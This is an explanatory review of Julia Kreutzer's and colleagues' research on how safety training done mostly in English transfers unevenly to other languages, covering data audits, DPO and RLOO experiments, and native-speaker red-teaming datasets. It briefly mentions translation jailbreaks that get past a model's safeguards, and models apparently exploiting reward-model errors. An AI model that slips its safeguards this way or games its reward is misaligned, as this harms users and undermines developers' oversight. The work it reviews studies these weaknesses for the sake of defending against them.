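# Julia Kreutzer on the gaps left by English-centred AI alignment and safety work

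## The argument and how it developed from 2018 to 2026

Julia Kreutzer is a computer scientist who works on multilingual language models. Since 2024, she and various co-authors have argued that developers teach their models to behave safely mostly in English, and that people who use the models in other languages get weaker protection. According to her profile page at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, she earned her doctorate at Heidelberg University, worked at Google Translate in Montreal, and is now a senior research scientist at Cohere Labs.

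Cohere Labs is the research arm of Cohere, which sells multilingual language models. Cohere stands to gain if customers and governments start to care about languages other than English, and its teams ran many of the experiments behind the argument. Most of the papers are joint work, and someone other than Kreutzer is the first author on several of the safety papers.

### What happens to a refusal outside English

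Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Translating Safety* that the data used to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for a leaflet calling for violence against a religious minority, are almost entirely in English. Before release, testers write red-teaming prompts to find out whether a model gives harmful answers, and developers use two kinds of training to teach the model to decline. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers, in this case refusals. In preference training, it learns to favour the better kind of answer from preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one marked.

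If the same request is made in Igbo and the training data contained no Igbo refusals, the model's response depends on cross-lingual transfer, in which what a model learned in one language carries over to its behaviour in another. Igbo is a low-resource language, meaning it has little text, labelled data or research support for building AI, regardless of how many people speak it. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) counted 1,487 Wikipedia articles in Igbo, which has 27 million speakers, and 91,002 in Afrikaans, which has 17.5 million.

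Testing the model in Igbo is difficult. A tester without Igbo-speaking colleagues may machine-translate the English prompts, which tends to produce unnatural wording (translationese). Peppin and colleagues warn that a translated prompt can also lose its harmful intent or stop making sense, and then a harmless answer is not evidence that the model is safe. The tester may also use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, but the judge may handle Igbo poorly too. Averaging the results across languages can hide poor performance in one of them. A model that refuses 99% of harmful prompts in nine languages and 40% in a tenth has an average refusal rate of 93%, although its worst-case score, the result in its weakest language, is 40%.

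A call to violence is a global harm because people almost everywhere recognise it as harmful. Local harms depend on a particular culture, history or group, and outsiders may miss them. A reviewer in Toronto may read a caste-based insult as an ordinary remark, and someone who starts from an English list of dangers is unlikely to think of it.

### The four claims

The case that Kreutzer and her co-authors make has four parts:

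1. Safety and preference training transfer unevenly. A model that refuses reliably in English may comply in another language.
2. Some harms are local, so translating English safety data will not cover them.
3. Developers must test a model in the languages people use, and test it rigorously. Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu*, hold that researchers on machine translation learned much of the necessary discipline long ago.
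4. Speakers of low-resource languages bear the risk when developers do none of this.

An experiment can measure how far a refusal carries over from English to Igbo, but it can only partly show whether Igbo speakers come to more harm. That also requires evidence about people and how they use the models. There is also a tension in the argument, because the better transfer between languages works, the less data each language needs of its own. The same authors who warn that transfer is uneven also rely on it when they say that a modest amount of multilingual data would help everyone.

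### Learning from noisy ratings

Kreutzer came to this subject from a narrower question, whether a translation system can learn from its users' reactions. On her website, she describes her doctoral research as "RLHF before it was cool", referring to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system to produce output that people rate more highly. Most preference training of chatbots developed from this method.

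Kreutzer was first author of two 2018 papers that tested the idea on real people instead of simulated ones. During an internship at eBay, she worked with star ratings that shoppers had left on machine translations of product titles from English into Spanish. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 titles, and found them close to worthless. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their averages did not correlate with the shoppers', and the annotators hardly agreed with one another. Shoppers had given one title for bean seeds a single star, while the annotators gave it an average of 4.66. The researchers suspected that some shoppers were rating the picture, the product or the whole purchase.

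Training on the star ratings barely changed the system's BLEU score, which measures how much the wording of a translation overlaps with that of a human one. The score was 28.38 before training and 28.19 or 28.41 afterwards, depending on the method. Training on random ratings instead also gave 28.19.

Clicks were more useful. A shopper who searches in Spanish and then clicks on a translated title has probably found the words they were looking for, so the team rewarded translations that reused words from the query. That system scored 34.52. Most of the gain came from training on product titles, which the original model had never seen. Training it on the logged translations, good and bad together, without using the clicks had already raised the score to 34.39. Using the clicks raised it slightly more and made the titles more likely to contain the shoppers' own words.

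Perhaps better raters would help. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, took German sentences from TED talks, produced 800 English translations of them, and recruited university students fluent in both languages. Sixteen students graded single translations from 1 to 5. Fourteen others compared two translations and picked the better one, or stated no preference. The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce:

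| How the researchers treated the ratings | Grades from 1 to 5 | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| As collected | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After correcting for harsh and lenient graders | 0.28 | not possible |
| After also dropping raters who contradicted themselves | 0.51 (8 raters left) | 0.39 (5 raters left) |

Eight hundred judgments are very few beside the millions of sentences that a translation system learns from. The team therefore trained a second model, a reward estimator, to predict how people would judge a translation they had not seen. From the grades it learned to predict a number. From the choices it learned through the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every translation a hidden score r and sets

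P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

Chatbot developers later trained their reward models with the same formula. In the 2018 experiment, rewards learned from grades raised the translation system's score from 27.0 to 28.1 BLEU, and those learned from choices raised it to 27.8. Human reference translations of the same kind of talk could have added up to 7 points.

Both papers concern noisy feedback, and their link to the later argument about English is indirect. Neither deals with harmful output, and German, Spanish and English are among the best-resourced languages in the world. The papers are relevant because preference data record human judgments, and fluent, willing people often disagree in those judgments. Discarding inconsistent raters reduces the amount of data, which is a serious problem if a team can find only five raters for a language and would have to discard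 three.

Two years later, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) used the finding to criticise work on the first language models trained with human preferences. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, they wrote that other groups were promoting pairwise choices for summarisation and language modelling without having evaluated how reliable those choices were. The criticism was fair, but they were less careful in citing the 2018 study as proof that choosing between two translations is no easier than grading one. They based this on reliability scores of 0.51 for grading and 0.39 for choosing, which came from eight and five raters respectively, after filtering. Before any correction, the two tasks were about equally reliable, and the students themselves had found choosing slightly easier.

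### Masakhane and the missing speakers

Kreutzer's work shifted towards African languages around 2020. Masakhane, an online research network for translating African languages, had begun in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning meeting. *Masakhane* (Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2020) set out the network's three aims, which were to build a community of African researchers in natural language processing (NLP), to produce datasets and tools, and to learn what works best for research spread across a continent. The network randomised the order of authors on that paper, so Kreutzer's place near the front doesn't show how much she contributed. Her most tangible contribution was Joey NMT, a small translation toolkit for beginners that she had written with Jasmijn Bastings and Stefan Riezler. Masakhane's tutorials used it so that newcomers could train a model on Google's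 Colab service without computers of their own.

Nekoto and colleagues, several dozen authors including Kreutzer, explained why language technology advances faster for some languages than for others. They described a "virtuous cycle" in pairs such as English and French, where existing text made translation systems possible and those systems led to more translations, tools and tests, which then improved the systems. The cycle never started for many African languages. People lacked keyboards for their own script, colonial governments had imprisoned authors who wrote in local languages, and in 2018 only 5 of the 2,695 affiliations at the five big NLP conferences were African.

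Within a year the network had more than 400 participants in at least 20 countries and had published 46 translation benchmarks, most of them from English into African languages. It then had speakers check the output, which nobody had done before for many of these languages. Eleven volunteers corrected 707 translations in ten days. Nearly all the models were trained on JW300, a collection of missionary texts, and scored fairly well on passages held back from it. They scored much lower on a COVID-19 questionnaire, where their translations were compared with the volunteers' corrections. The Igbo model fell from 34.85 BLEU to 11.94, and the model for Dendi, a language of Benin and its neighbours, fell from 22.30 to 0.27.

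The numbers are rough, since the questionnaire had 39 items and most languages had a single evaluator. Yoruba's score even rose, from 38.62 to 85.92. Part of the Igbo result reflects dialect, because the model mixed several dialects and the evaluator had to settle on one. But a correction starts from the machine's own wording, which tends to raise the machine's score, so the drops are more informative. These results are the first solid support for the later demand that people test models in the language itself, with speakers involved. The work was still about translation quality and did not address safety.

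### Aya and the turn to safety

In 2022 Kreutzer was first author of *Quality at a Glance*, an audit of the web text used to train multilingual systems. She then joined Cohere's research lab, called Cohere For AI at the time, and turned to large language models. The lab's main multilingual effort was Aya, a project to build open datasets and models for many languages. Her page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists her second to last of 17 authors on the 2024 Aya model paper, a position that often goes to senior researchers in this field.

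Aya's developers had to deal with the Igbo problem because the model was to work in 101 languages and nobody had example refusals in most of them. According to Peppin and colleagues, they used a method called safety context distillation. They took published harmful prompts, had a stronger "teacher" model write varied refusals, translated these automatically into the other languages, and fine-tuned Aya on the result. Human experts judged that harmful answers to adversarial prompts fell by 78 to 89%, but the general quality of the answers fell too. The method also inherits the weaknesses of machine translation and covers only harms that appear in the published prompts.

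To cover the others, the lab paid native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino, to write their own red-teaming prompts and label each harm as global or local. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) used those prompts to test whether one model can learn to avoid both kinds of harm.

*Translating Safety*, which Cohere For AI published in December 2024, brought this research to policymakers. Aidan Peppin was its first author and Kreutzer the fifth of six. That year 16 companies had signed safety commitments in Seoul, and an international network of AI safety institutes had held its first meeting. The primer's complaint was that such efforts often overlooked language altogether. It asked developers to

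- cover the languages and cultures in which they release a model,
- work on multilingual safety throughout training,
- add more languages even when they have little data for them,
- report which languages a model covers, and
- employ annotators who know the cultures in question.

Nearly all the research in the primer is Cohere's own. This matters most for its advice to add languages, because the promised gains in robustness and safety "for all users", including English speakers, depend on how well a few of the lab's experiments generalise.

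### The Multilingual Divide

The fullest statement of the argument came in May 2025, in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*. This time Kreutzer was the second of 16 authors. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) wrote for policymakers and governance experts as well as researchers, and set out to explain why the gap between languages exists and keeps growing.

Their answer is a feedback loop in how models are trained and graded. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, and rely on LLM judges to grade the results. In English both work well. A strong model writes good examples, a strong judge picks out the best, and the next model is stronger. In Igbo the model writes faulty examples and the judge cannot reliably tell which are faulty, so developers have neither good training data nor a trustworthy measure of progress.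 This repeats Masakhane's cycle, except that in 2020 the cycle depended on people who wrote, translated and corrected texts. Now much of it depends on the models, so a language that starts behind has fewer ways to catch up.

The loop is more a plausible mechanism than a measured one. Even if it operates, models can improve at Igbo every year while falling further behind English. How safe a model is in Igbo probably matters more to Igbo users than how far it trails English. The gap matters to anyone who treats an English safety test as evidence about the whole model.

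*The Multilingual Divide* also argues that harm needs no malicious user. Much of the early attention went to jailbreaks, where someone translates a forbidden request into a low-resource language to get past a model's safeguards. Such an attacker may speak perfect English and live anywhere. The paper is more concerned with people who ask an honest question in the only language they know well and receive a false, biased or abusive answer because nobody trained or tested the model for that language. Blocking attackers would not help them. The argument is therefore also about fairness, since the people exposed are largely those whom the technology already serves worst.

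Peppin and colleagues recommend that funders and governments support the creation of multilingual datasets, that developers disclose which languages their models cover, and that researchers who work on neglected languages get access to computing power. Disclosure is the cheapest of these and would help direct the other two, because outsiders could see which languages are not covered. But the Masakhane results had already shown that a developer can list a language as covered on the basis of a test score that its speakers would dispute. Datasets and computing power are expensive, and companies such as Cohere would be among those able to use the data.

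In the same month, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), with Kreutzer as last author, reviewed nearly 300 publications and reported that safety research itself centres on English. By 2026 the industry was describing the problem in similar terms. Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, states in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The brief covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, which are global harms in Kreutzer's sense. Kreutzer's own recent work has gone further into culture. *The Culture Funnel*, one of the latest papers Mila lists for her, argues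 that explicit cultural content declines sharply in the data for the later stages of training, when a model learns what to refuse.

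## Audits of safety papers and training data

Kreutzer has worked on three audits that count what is missing or faulty for languages other than English. They cover web text, safety papers, and the datasets that developers use at successive stages of training. These counts can show that good data or research is scarce, but not whether models treat people worse as a result.

### Web text checked by hand

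By 2021 anyone could download automatically collected web text in more than a hundred languages, but almost nobody had looked at the text in the smaller languages. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked 205 corpora from five popular datasets, each corpus covering one language or language pair. They recruited 51 volunteers, together proficient in about 70 languages, and drew 100 random lines from each corpus. A single volunteer marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all, and also checked that paired translations matched. For languages that nobody on the team spoke, volunteers used dictionaries and web searches.

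Of the 205 corpora, 15 had no correct sentences in the sample, and in 87 (42%) less than half the text was usable. Much of the "Shona" in one dataset was Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi. A matching program paired an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. In JW300, the missionary collection on which Masakhane trained its translation models, 48 sections labelled as sign languages contained text in other languages, mostly English or Spanish.

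| Dataset | Corpora checked | Correct lines, all languages counted equally | Correct lines, weighted by corpus size | Corpora less than half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

The two averages help explain why so few people had noticed. More than 63% of the lines in mC4 come from its eight largest languages, where the text is nearly perfect, so a developer who samples lines at random will conclude that the data are clean.

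Bad text seems to affect the models that learn from it. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their results with the scores of a translation model trained on similar data, for the 21 languages where they had both. The share of correct text correlated with translation quality at 0.44, the amount of text at 0.66, and the estimated number of good sentences at 0.73. Quantity apparently mattered more than cleanliness, though 21 languages are too few to be confident about the difference. Cleaning can also leave a small language with very little text. Filtering the Lingala corpus with a language-identification program raised the correct share from 8% to 80%, but kept only about 3,000 of its 22,000 sentences.

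Kreutzer and her co-authors used "representation washing" to mean the false impression of progress created when a dataset lists many languages but has little usable text in some of them. Their 42% figure does not apply to web corpora in general, because they deliberately focused on the smallest ones and on languages for which they could find speakers. They also told volunteers to be forgiving, so the corpora they checked may be worse than reported. Volunteers who didn't know a language were fairly reliable. On a subset of CCAligned, they agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time about whether a line was correct.

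The audit measured quality rather than safety and is now mostly of historical interest. Its most safety-related measure was a count of pornographic lines, which made up more than 10% of the sample in 11 of the CCAligned languages.

### Five years of safety papers

For the second audit, Yong and colleagues, with Kreutzer as one of two corresponding authors, collected papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They chose these venues because they expected more linguistic variety there than at general machine learning conferences. A keyword filter found nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. The team reviewed these by hand, discarded 28% as unrelated to language model safety, and labelled the rest by topic and by the languages studied. If a paper did not name its languages, they looked up the datasets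 it used.

To test the labels, pairs of annotators independently labelled four sets of 20 papers. Cohen's kappa, an agreement measure on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, averaged between 0.80 and 0.83 for a paper's topic, whether it covered any language besides English, and whether it named its languages. The annotators' lists of languages overlapped by 96% on average. Agreement was far higher than among Kreutzer's translation raters in 2018, as one would expect, because the question of which languages a paper studies usually has a right answer.

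Papers that dealt only with English rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while all other papers rose from 1 to 35. The difference between the two groups grew from 5 to 83, which the authors describe as a widening language gap. The gap widened in absolute terms, but safety research as a whole grew very fast and stayed about as English as before. Papers that covered another language made up 14% of the total in 2020 (1 of 7), 24% in 2023 (8 of 34) and 23% in 2024 (35 of 153).

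Chinese, the second most common language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Most other languages appeared in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, featured in a single paper covering around 30 languages, which left little room to examine what is specific to Afrikaans. Papers devoted to one language other than English were more likely to appear at a workshop than English-only papers (25% against 17%). English dominated every topic, most of all preference training and jailbreaks, and there was almost no multilingual work on privacy or policy.

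The finding that I would expect to surprise most readers is about labelling.

Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never name the language studied, while every paper on another language does. When a paper omits the language, readers can easily mistake a result about English for a result about language models in general.

Yong and colleagues also reviewed the top models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Of the 24 that came with a technical report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 had reports describing safety training and red-teaming in several languages. Companies may do such work without publishing it, so the actual number could be higher.

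The keyword filter is the survey's weakest point. Someone who studies hate speech in Arabic or Hindi may never write the word "safety", and the filter would miss that paper. The survey could also miss papers because of the venues it chose. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 multilingual safety papers from June 2021 to June 2025, of which 13 were preprints and 3 had appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference that the ACL survey left out. It also criticised the survey for extracting only basic information about each paper. Its own review found a similar imbalance between languages. The datasets it reviewed covered 111 languages, but about 90% of them included at least one of the best-resourced languages and only 8% included any language with almost no digital presence.

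*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78%) were exclusively in English. In the ACL survey, 169 of 218 papers (also 78%) were English-only, so the imbalance is probably real and not a product of the keywords.

The counts identify languages in which safety has had little or no testing, but they don't measure how models behave in those languages. A model may behave well in Chinese even though few papers have tested it, and English papers would be enough if safety training carried over perfectly between languages.

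Yong and colleagues suggested that conference organisers publish the field in OpenReview, the paper submission system, where authors can already list the languages they studied. This would take little effort and would let anyone repeat the count every year without relying on keywords. Organisers could also set up special tracks on multilingual safety and run shared workshop tasks on multilingual benchmarks.

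### Reviews published in 2026

It is hard to say whether the gap has narrowed since 2024. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, August 2026) is a systematic review that started from about 1,500 records in three databases. Automatic filters cut these to 242, a language model screened them down to 70, and the authors kept 50. Many of the 50 date from 2025 or 2026, and they include new benchmarks built around local harms in Southeast Asia, South Asia and Kazakhstan. African languages have far fewer benchmarks. The review names three, one of which tests refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala.

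Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the safety gap persists, but they excluded studies that dealt only with English, so their review cannot show whether English's share of the field has shrunk.

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026. Native speakers wrote all the material in only 8 of them, and most of the others mix native, translated and synthetic text. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten that test general ability. Mustafa and Wu take this as a sign that collecting native data is more established for general ability, but they included those ten as models of good method, so the comparison is weak. The 2026 reviews describe a growing body of work outside English, with more of it written directly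 in the language studied, but give no figure for English-only papers after 2024.

### Cultural content at each stage of training

The third audit, *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), returns to training data. Kreutzer and Marzieh Fadaee were its joint senior authors. The team argue that a model cannot learn local norms from data that rarely refer to them. They used Command A, a Cohere language model, to tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets by subject, task, place and cultural content. Cultural content included facts about customs, shared values, behaviour in social situations and stereotypes, and a general category for things like local currencies and translation requests.

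| Stage of training | Dataset | Items tagged | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web text | CulturaX | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Instruction data for SFT | Dolci Instruct | 1.51 million | 12.1% |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| Reasoning data | OpenThoughts | 110,000 | 0.8% |

The decline is not steady. Sahu and colleagues write that the preference data contain even less cultural material than the instruction data. The preference data do contain fewer cultural items, but not a smaller share of them, mostly because the two datasets have different mixes of subjects. Mathematics problems, which seldom mention culture, make up 42% of the instruction data and 4% of the preference data. Within seven of the eleven subject areas, including law, medicine and the humanities, the preference data do have the smaller share of cultural items.

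The first drop, from 65% to 12%, is partly due to the method. The researchers gave Command A whole documents from the pretraining data but only the users' prompts from the later datasets, and a long web page is much more likely to mention a festival than a one-line question. They sampled 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each other language, so the 65% describes a sample with much more linguistic variety than the web. The four datasets also come from different teams, so no single developer's training data went through this exact sequence, and the data behind most commercial models are secret.

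When the researchers added languages to a dataset one at a time, starting with English, the share of cultural items soon stopped rising, while the number of countries mentioned kept growing. Cultural items in a given language often concern a country where it is spoken. Of those that named a place, 73% in Amharic were about Ethiopia and 74% in Portuguese were about Brazil. But the cultural share depends on where the text comes from and what it is about. Translating a set of algebra problems into Amharic, for example, adds a language but no cultural content. In the Aya Dataset, for which volunteers around the world wrote their own prompts, 68% of the items were cultural.

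All these figures depend on how a tagger identifies culture, which people also disagree about. Three native speakers in each of seven language groups labelled 100 prompts. Their agreement on culture, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Agreement between Command A and the majority of annotators ranged from 0.11 in Traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Some of the disagreement may be about which kind of culture a prompt involves, whereas the shares depend only on whether it involves any. Labels this noisy can support a contrast between 65% and 0.8%, but they are poor support for one between 12% and 18%. The check included no African languages, unless Arabic is counted as one.

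The audit does not measure harm. The researchers removed toxic items before the analysis, which makes sense for a study of cultural knowledge, but the counts therefore leave out abusive text, where many local harms would appear.

They tested whether their tags could improve a model. In one experiment, they took Tiny Aya Global, a finished Cohere model with 3.35 billion parameters, and trained it further on only the cultural part of a translated version of the instruction data. The score on NormAd, which asks whether behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country, rose by only 0.2 points, and the score on a mathematics test fell by 5.0.

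In the other experiment, they trained the unfinished base model on all the translated data, with the tags written into the prompts and answers as markers. Compared with the same training without markers, this raised the model's score by 8.0 points on NormAd and 6.0 on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and lowered it by 1.0 point on BLEnD, which tests everyday knowledge about different countries. The NormAd gain appeared on multilingual prompts that the model answered directly, but when it reasoned step by step first, the markers lowered its score from 68.6 to 64.7. Each figure comes from a single run. Even with markers, the model scored 47.3 on BBQ, against 67.0 for Tiny Aya Global.

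The two experiments fit the paper's subtitle, *You Can't Align What isn't in the Data*, rather badly. Training on a higher concentration of cultural examples did little, while the markers helped without adding any examples. The markers also recorded subject, task and place, so the gain may not come from the cultural tags. Sahu and colleagues point out that other teams have had more success with data collected specifically to teach culture, and suggest that filtering a general dataset is a poor substitute. They may well be right, but their experiments did not include specially collected data.

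## Experiments on training models in several languages

Researchers can test whether safety training in English protects people who use other languages by varying the languages in the training data and comparing the resulting models. Kreutzer co-wrote three such studies in 2024, and other groups studied the question again in 2026. The results are relevant to the first two claims, that safety training transfers unevenly and that some harms are local.

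### How DPO works

Most of these experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In her 2018 work on translation, Kreutzer trained a reward estimator and then used it to train the translation system. DPO needs no separate reward model. An answer's reward is high if training has made the model more likely to produce it.

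To measure this, developers keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, and π_ref(y) the probability that the frozen copy gives it. The reward is then β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where the constant β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

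loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

Here y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ is the worse one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the full derivation, in which the reward has another term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels because both answers have the same prompt.

Suppose y⁺ refuses a harmful request, y⁻ complies with it, and β is 0.1. Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the refusal ten times as likely and the compliant answer a tenth as likely, the expression in the brackets becomes 0.1 × (2.30 + 2.30) = 0.46. Its σ is 0.61, and the loss falls to 0.49. If both answers became a tenth as likely, the loss would stay at 0.69, because it depends only on the difference between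 the two logarithms.

The formula has no term for language. If all the pairs are in English, a refusal in Igbo becomes more likely only to the extent that the model processes the two languages the same way.

### Preference data in one, five or 23 languages

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) measured how preference training transfers between languages in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. They started from Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters that covers 23 languages, and trained copies of it on four datasets. Three had 50,000 preference pairs each, either all in English, in five languages, or in all 23 with about 2,000 pairs per language. The fourth had 230,000 pairs in 23 languages.

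The team compared DPO, which trains a model on a fixed set of answers, with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that Kreutzer had worked on with Arash Ahmadian and others. In RLOO, the model generates new answers during training and a separate reward model scores them. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on 200 general prompts per language. Ties were possible, so the table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points.

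| Preference data | DPO, English | DPO, average of 23 languages | RLOO, English | RLOO, average of 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 pairs | 18.5 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 pairs | 22.0 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 18.6 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 pairs | 8.0 | 9.9 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 pairs | 26.5 | 11.2 | 18.0 | 16.4 |

With the same number of pairs, training on 23 languages instead of English alone raised the average win rate from 43.3% to 47.0% for DPO and from 46.4% to 54.0% for RLOO. English-only training with DPO produced a gain of 18.5 points in English and 2 points in the other 22 languages, so about a ninth of the improvement carried over. With RLOO, the other languages gained about 7 points, which was most of the improvement in English. The English figures are rough, since a sample of 200 prompts leaves a margin of error of around 12 points.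 Still, transfer seems to depend on the training method as well as on the languages in the data.

Training on five languages produced most of the benefit under RLOO. The net gain in the 18 languages outside that set was 19.4 points, slightly more than the average over all 23. On a separate summarisation task, however, training on 23 languages instead of five raised the win rate from 65.1% to 70.7%. RLOO's performance deteriorated partway through training on the largest dataset. Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, which may be less reliable in some languages.

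This experiment measured helpfulness on test prompts chosen to avoid cultural references. The "unseen" languages were missing only from the preference data, since Aya 23 had already been trained on all of them. None of them is as poorly resourced as Igbo.

Other experiments from the same year found stronger transfer. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model in one language and used it to align models in others. People preferred the aligned models' answers in up to about 70% of comparisons, and a reward model from a different language sometimes worked better than one from the same language. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li and colleagues (2024) trained mGPT, a small multilingual model, using DPO with English data only. Its probability of continuing a text with something toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages.

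The mGPT result is strong evidence against any general claim that English safety training makes a model safer only in English. But avoiding abusive wording probably transfers to other languages more easily than refusing harmful requests, because refusing depends on understanding what the user wants.

### Translated refusals in Aya 101

In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) describe using safety context distillation, in which a model imitates a teacher's refusals, to train Aya 101, the Aya project's 101-language model. They used 1,360 harmful prompts per language, and the teacher was an early version of Aya instructed to reject harmful requests. They trained the final model on the prompts and refusals without that instruction, and this data made up 3% of the training mix by weight.

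Speakers of English, Arabic and Hindi judged the answers to 120 held-out prompts per language. The share of harmful answers fell from 89–90% to 4–11%, a relative reduction of 88–96%. Cohere's policy papers quote a smaller reduction of 78–89%.

Before safety training, the model was almost equally harmful in all three languages, which supports the view that a safety gap between languages comes from uneven safety training. In GPT-4's grading, which covered more languages, fewer answers were harmful in Zulu (65%) and Scottish Gaelic (71%) than in English, apparently because the model was too weak in those languages to give useful instructions. This means a model can become more dangerous in a language as its ability in that language improves, unless its safety training keeps up.

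The treatment had modest drawbacks. Benchmark scores fell by 0.2 to 3.2 points, and annotators found the refusals apologetic and repetitive. On ordinary prompts, people preferred the untreated model's answers 36% of the time and the treated model's 28%, with the rest ties. The larger uncertainty is whether the translated refusals worked in 90 of the 101 languages. Üstün and colleagues tested only the other 11 because they doubted the quality of the machine translation in some languages.

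Peppin and colleagues defend translated training data in *The Multilingual Divide*. They acknowledge that it contains translationese but argue that, for rare languages, the extra volume outweighs the loss of quality. Dang and colleagues, by contrast, blame heavy reliance on translation for the weak results of an earlier project that preference-trained models in 26 languages.

Data from *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* help reconcile the two views. For a general-purpose dataset, GPT-4 chose between a translated English answer and one that Command R+, a large Cohere model, had written directly in the language. It preferred the direct answer 80% of the time in Spanish and 74% in French, but only 43% in Hindi. Translation is a poor choice for languages a model already writes well, but it may be the best one available for the rest, which include most of the low-resource languages that most concern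 Peppin and colleagues.

### Local and global harms in the Prism experiment

For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) built the Aya Red-teaming dataset, a collection of 7,419 prompts written by native speakers of eight languages. Kreutzer was the fifth of the paper's seven authors. The speakers labelled 34% of the prompts as local harms. One Filipino prompt is a question about why the Badjao should not be educated. A reader could miss what is wrong with it without knowing that the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out.

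The boundary between the two kinds of harm is blurry. The share of local harms ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino, and according to the guidelines, many annotators chose the wrong label. One French prompt labelled a "local harm" is a request for ideas to expose police incompetence and cut police funding, which many people would consider ordinary politics.

A few thousand prompts without answers are not enough for preference training, so the team built the data in steps:

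1. They took 100 seed prompts per language, half global and half local, and had Command R+ rephrase them into many variants.
2. Command R+ and a larger Aya model each answered the variants, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. This gave 5,457 preference pairs about safety.
3. They added 30,000 general-purpose pairs, so that safety made up about 15% of the mix, which they considered realistic for a commercial model.
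4. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model with SFT on the preferred answers, with DPO, or with SFT followed by DPO.

Aya 23 does not cover Serbian or Filipino, so the experiments used only the other six languages: English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. Filipino, the language of the Badjao prompt, had the largest share of local harms of the eight.

| Training | Harmful answers | Wins against the original model | Translation from English (spBLEU, a variant of BLEU) |
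|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.3% | – | 32.3 |
| SFT on randomly chosen answers | 21.0% | 58.8% | 28.5 |
| SFT on preferred answers | 13.6% | 67.4% | 29.5 |
| DPO alone | 22.4% | 48.0% | 31.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.2% | 71.0% | 25.7 |

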